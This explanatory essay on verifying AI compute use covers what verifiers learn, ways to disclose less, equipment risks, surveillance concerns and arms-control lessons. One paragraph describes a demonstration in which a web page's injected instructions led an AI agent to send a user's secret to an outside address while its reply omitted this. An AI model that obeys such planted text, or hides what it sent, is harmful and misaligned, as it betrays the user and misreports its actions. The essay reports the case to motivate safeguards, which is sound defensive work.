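Customers have the most to lose. Anyone who copies a developer's weights has the finished model, and the developer's code and training data would help a competitor build the next one. Even from usage records alone, a competitor that learned a developer had rented 10,000 H100s for 100 days could estimate that the developer's next model would take about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and roughly when the training would end.

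Traffic records can also reveal how much business a chatbot does. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that services that send their answers token by token add about 200 bytes of packaging to each one. Ten terabytes of such traffic a day would mean about 50 billion tokens, and anyone could multiply that by the published price to estimate sales. The chatbot's users have secrets too. Data brokers have reportedly sold chatbot transcripts that included patient information entered by healthcare workers, according to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*

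The provider would reveal its spare capacity, breakdowns and largest customers, which would help its competitors. A detailed plan of its network and monitoring equipment would help attackers.

A government may run military or intelligence work on the chips being checked. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China declare all training runs above a threshold. Monitors checking the declarations could also learn how quickly the other country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

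How much the verifier learns depends on the evidence it receives.

| Evidence | What the verifier learns | What stays hidden if the method works |
|---|---|---|
| Usage records | Each customer's identity, chips, dates and estimated computation | Code, data and weights |
| Captured traffic | From hashes alone, when data crossed the boundary. From the traffic itself, prompts and answers | With hashes alone, all the content |
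| Training transcript | Code, settings, data and weights | Nothing, unless the checking takes place in a sealed cluster |
| Attestation | Which chip it is and what software the machine started | Data, weights and the purpose of the job |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a claim is true, plus whatever the claim states, such as a number of operations | Everything else |

The last column is somewhat optimistic, because a verifier can combine sources. Heim and colleagues caution that some measurements of how busy a chip is could reveal details of the customer's data. Daley adds that a series of harmless-looking attestations might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images, power use and job advertisements. The verifier can also store the records and analyse them years later with better AI.

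### Ways to disclose less

The simplest precaution is to hand over **hashes, or digital fingerprints, instead of the data itself**. The verifier sees none of the content until it asks for the data behind some of the hashes. The provider has to keep all the data until then, because the verifier could ask for any of it. Hashes give little protection to short or predictable entries. If a register contained hashes of customers' names, anyone could hash the names of the hundred largest AI companies and look for matches. Adding a secret random number to each name before hashing it prevents this.

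The provider can insist that the data behind the hashes be **checked inside a sealed cluster**. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) deals with audits in which both sides have secrets, which is the case here if the verifier keeps some of its tests secret, as Shavit recommends for training transcripts. The check runs in a trusted execution environment. Before sending anything, each side examines the attestation to confirm that the agreed software is running. Both sides still depend on the chip's manufacturer. If the chip's secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to certify its chips, neither side can trust the attestation.

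Attestation also doesn't stop an approved program from sending data out. In a demonstration in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), a web page tricked an AI agent into sending a user's secret to an outside address. The agent's answer gave only some opening hours and didn't mention the message. The paper's proposed system, CORDE, records each outgoing message before it leaves so that the user can check later. The record can expose a leak but can't undo it, so Shavit's requirement that the cluster have no outside connection still matters.

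Sealing the cluster limits the verifier to the tests both sides agreed on. An inspector who read the code might notice a reference to an undeclared cluster, but a program that only compares weights would miss it.

**Yes-or-no outputs** limit how much information can leave the cluster. At 10,000 outputs a day, a corrupted checking program would need about two million years to leak a one-terabyte model. It could leak a 256-bit encryption key within a day, but about half the outputs carrying the key would have to be failures, which an honest provider would notice at once.

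The verifier can still learn a lot by asking many questions. Suppose it knows that a run used between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP and can ask whether the run exceeded any figure it chooses. If each question halves the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, ten answers give the run's size to within 1 per cent. The two sides should therefore fix the thresholds in advance and limit the number of questions. These restrictions give the verifier less assurance, because the answer "below the threshold" doesn't distinguish a run at 99 per cent of the threshold from one at 10 per cent.

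**Customer numbers in place of names** would let a regulator add up a customer's jobs without being told who the customer is. Every provider has to use the same number for the same customer, or the total will miss a training run split across providers. The numbers would do little to hide the customers that matter most, since few companies rent 10,000 H100s and some of them announce it. Someone also has to keep the list that links numbers to names, and keep it secret.

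**An auditor bound by contract** can read everything, follow up suspicions and give the regulator only a conclusion. This needs no new technology and probably gives a domestic regulator the most assurance for the least effort. But the auditor can't forget what they have read, and the contract only provides for compensation after a leak. The regulator also has to trust an auditor whom the provider may be paying. Between rival states, no court could enforce the contract.

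Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep their records private and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This protects innocent customers well, but the verifier's main evidence that no unreported run took place would be that the provider reported nothing, which would also be true of a careless provider.

### When the verifier's equipment is the risk

A device that hashes traffic has to read it first. In the design that Cankaya and colleagues propose, the device could sit behind the point where the data centre decrypts traffic, so it would handle users' prompts in plain text. A transmitter hidden in the device could then send those prompts to an eavesdropper.

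The main safeguard is that the provider recalculates every hash itself, as described earlier. *If you can't trust, then verify*, an essay that explains a related proposal by Cankaya, adds that the device is allowed to send out only a counter, a hash and a signature, and that the provider relays these messages itself. Cankaya and colleagues also re-time the messages, because a device could otherwise encode secrets in the pauses between them.

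The device could also weaken security by accident. It overwrites some of the technical fields in network packets so that the provider can't hide data there. If the new values followed a fixed rule, an attacker could predict them and hijack connections. Cankaya and colleagues therefore have the two sides generate random values together, in a procedure like a joint coin toss.

Features inside the chip are harder for the provider to watch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a substantial but narrowing gap between the attestation cloud companies use today and attestation that could resist a state with physical access to the chip.

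The archive of stored traffic is another target for theft. The provider must keep the traffic for as long as the verifier may ask about it, including conversations that the provider would otherwise have deleted or never recorded. A shorter storage period would reduce the damage from a theft, but it would also give the verifier less time to investigate a training run that was discovered late.

Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet sensors and network taps thoroughly and restrict what these devices can do. They are particularly wary of equipment that can also enforce rules, such as by switching chips off, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. A reporting rule doesn't need a remote off switch, so leaving the switch out removes that danger without reducing assurance.

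### The dispute over surveillance

Reuel and colleagues warn that some ways of verifying computation "could enable far-reaching control and monitoring of AI chips", and that someone could use them to spy on people doing legitimate work. Equipment installed to detect training runs of 10^26 FLOP can usually detect much smaller jobs too, and a government could easily lower the threshold. To limit the regulator's power, Reuel and colleagues suggest collecting data only when a chip owner volunteers it and ruling out remote monitoring and control.

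Providers with something to hide won't want to volunteer information, but voluntary disclosure could still work if refusing had consequences, such as losing government contracts or facing an inspection. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. However, harsher consequences would make disclosure less voluntary.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that fears of surveillance under chip rules are exaggerated. It defends Plan A, a proposal under which the United States and China would know where all AI chips are, against critics who called it a "global panopticon". The essay compares the plan to the American rules for controlled medicines such as the sedative Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply costs $14 and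 most people never notice the rules. The essay concedes that these rules cause doctors and patients a lot of trouble and sometimes contribute to shortages. It argues that chip rules should be easier to apply because they concern fewer and larger companies, and because H100s cost about $40,000 each and aren't used in personal laptops.

The comparison works well for registering and inspecting chips. It is less reassuring about records of how people use them, because pharmacies also enter each sale of a controlled medicine in a database that every doctor in the state can search. Plan A would eventually let either country halt the chips remotely, which has no equivalent in the regulation of medicines.

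The burden also depends on the threshold. At 10^26 FLOP, only a few very large customers need close attention. At the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the classification rule described earlier would flag a single server with eight H100s after a year of use. Those chips cost about $320,000, which many universities and small companies can afford. A good compromise would be to add up every customer's chip-hours from invoices and collect more intrusive evidence only from customers above a much higher limit.

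Chinese authorities object to who controls the technology. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The regulator's worry is reasonable even if the allegation was wrong, because attestation and location checks rely on keys that an American company installs and certifies. Heim and colleagues point out that the Chinese and US governments can both compel companies to help them. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens and companies to assist the intelligence services, and in 2022 the US government ordered Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

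Baker and colleagues argue that China has a reason to accept some monitoring anyway, because if the United States could verify how buyers used exported chips, it might not need blanket export bans, and Chinese companies could buy more chips. That is a real incentive, but it doesn't make the keys trustworthy. External devices that both countries have inspected would address the objection better than features built into the chip, although nobody has yet shown that the devices work at full scale.

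Allies have similar concerns on a smaller scale. European judges twice struck down agreements for transferring personal data to the United States because the agreements didn't protect privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that an American provider could report a customer in an allied country to that country's own government. The American verifier would then have to rely on the ally to check the report and pass on anything important.

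### Providers with a stake in their customers

Many of these safeguards rely on the provider being neutral between its customers and the verifier, but Google trains its own models, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues see unusually strong incentives for false reporting in such cases, because the provider and the developer both profit if the developer advances quickly. Even a provider with no shares in the customer would have a financial reason not to report an unregistered run of 10^26 FLOP, since the customer would have paid it roughly $140 million.

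The same relationships threaten other customers' confidentiality. A provider may collect detailed readings of power, memory and network use to distinguish training from inference. If it also develops AI, its researchers would like to learn from these readings how a competitor trains its models. Customers would have good reason to demand that the readings go to a separate team or straight to an outside verifier. That would also make it harder for the provider to alter them.

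Heim and colleagues recommend more outside scrutiny of linked companies and protection for whistleblowers. For the longer term, they suggest making a provider's licence, or its access to the newest chips, depend on following the rules. They also mention using competition law to limit the partnerships that create the strongest temptation to collude. When a provider owns part of a customer, the verifier should trust the provider's records about that customer no more than the provider's records about its own training.

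### Lessons from arms control

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered to allow three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites, which would also give them a chance to spy. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

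The openness needed to prove compliance can also reveal weaknesses to an enemy, according to the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote. Better technology can make agreements harder to reach if it improves espionage as much as monitoring, according to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021).

Some arms inspections have checked compliance while limiting what inspectors could see. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying only containers big enough to hold a banned missile. Missiles are large and have one purpose, whereas an AI cluster can switch from running a chatbot to working on a weapons programme without any visible change.

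Daley expects a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying releases less data, leaving more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. His main remedy, which he calls *filterability*, is to let monitors extract only the answer to the agreed question and to let the inspected state check what they collected, kept and passed on.

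An article in Lawfare argues that cryptography can protect customers' secrets during verification, because one side can run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result without revealing the data. The argument is strong for the content of a job. A verifier that asks for 3,000 zero-knowledge proofs instead of 300 gains assurance but learns very little more about the model. Sealed clusters offer nearly the same protection if the chips and the building are secure.

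Cryptography helps much less with the rest of the claim. To show that no large run went unreported, the provider has to let someone count its chips, meter its data halls and confirm which machines were idle. These checks reveal how much computing power the provider has, where its chips are and how heavily they are used, and more precise checks reveal more. Meters accurate enough to rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP at a provider with 100,000 chips would also show when each part of the fleet was busy.

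Keeping government work secret can conflict with verification. If a state exempts 5,000 of those 100,000 chips from all checks, they could perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 18 months, almost enough for a run at the American threshold. The state can't keep this work secret and also assure the verifier that the chips weren't used for a large training run, unless they are in small groups that can't work together.

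AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* reports that sceptics often argue that states would reject monitoring that leaked secrets and that the tools to prevent leaks aren't yet robust. However, Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight at all, and described this as a fragile political choice.

Daley would start testing before governments commit to fixed positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades trying out methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants AI laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers to work in much shorter cycles, measuring what each tool detects, how quickly it warns and what information it leaks. Governments would still have to decide how large a hidden training run they could tolerate.
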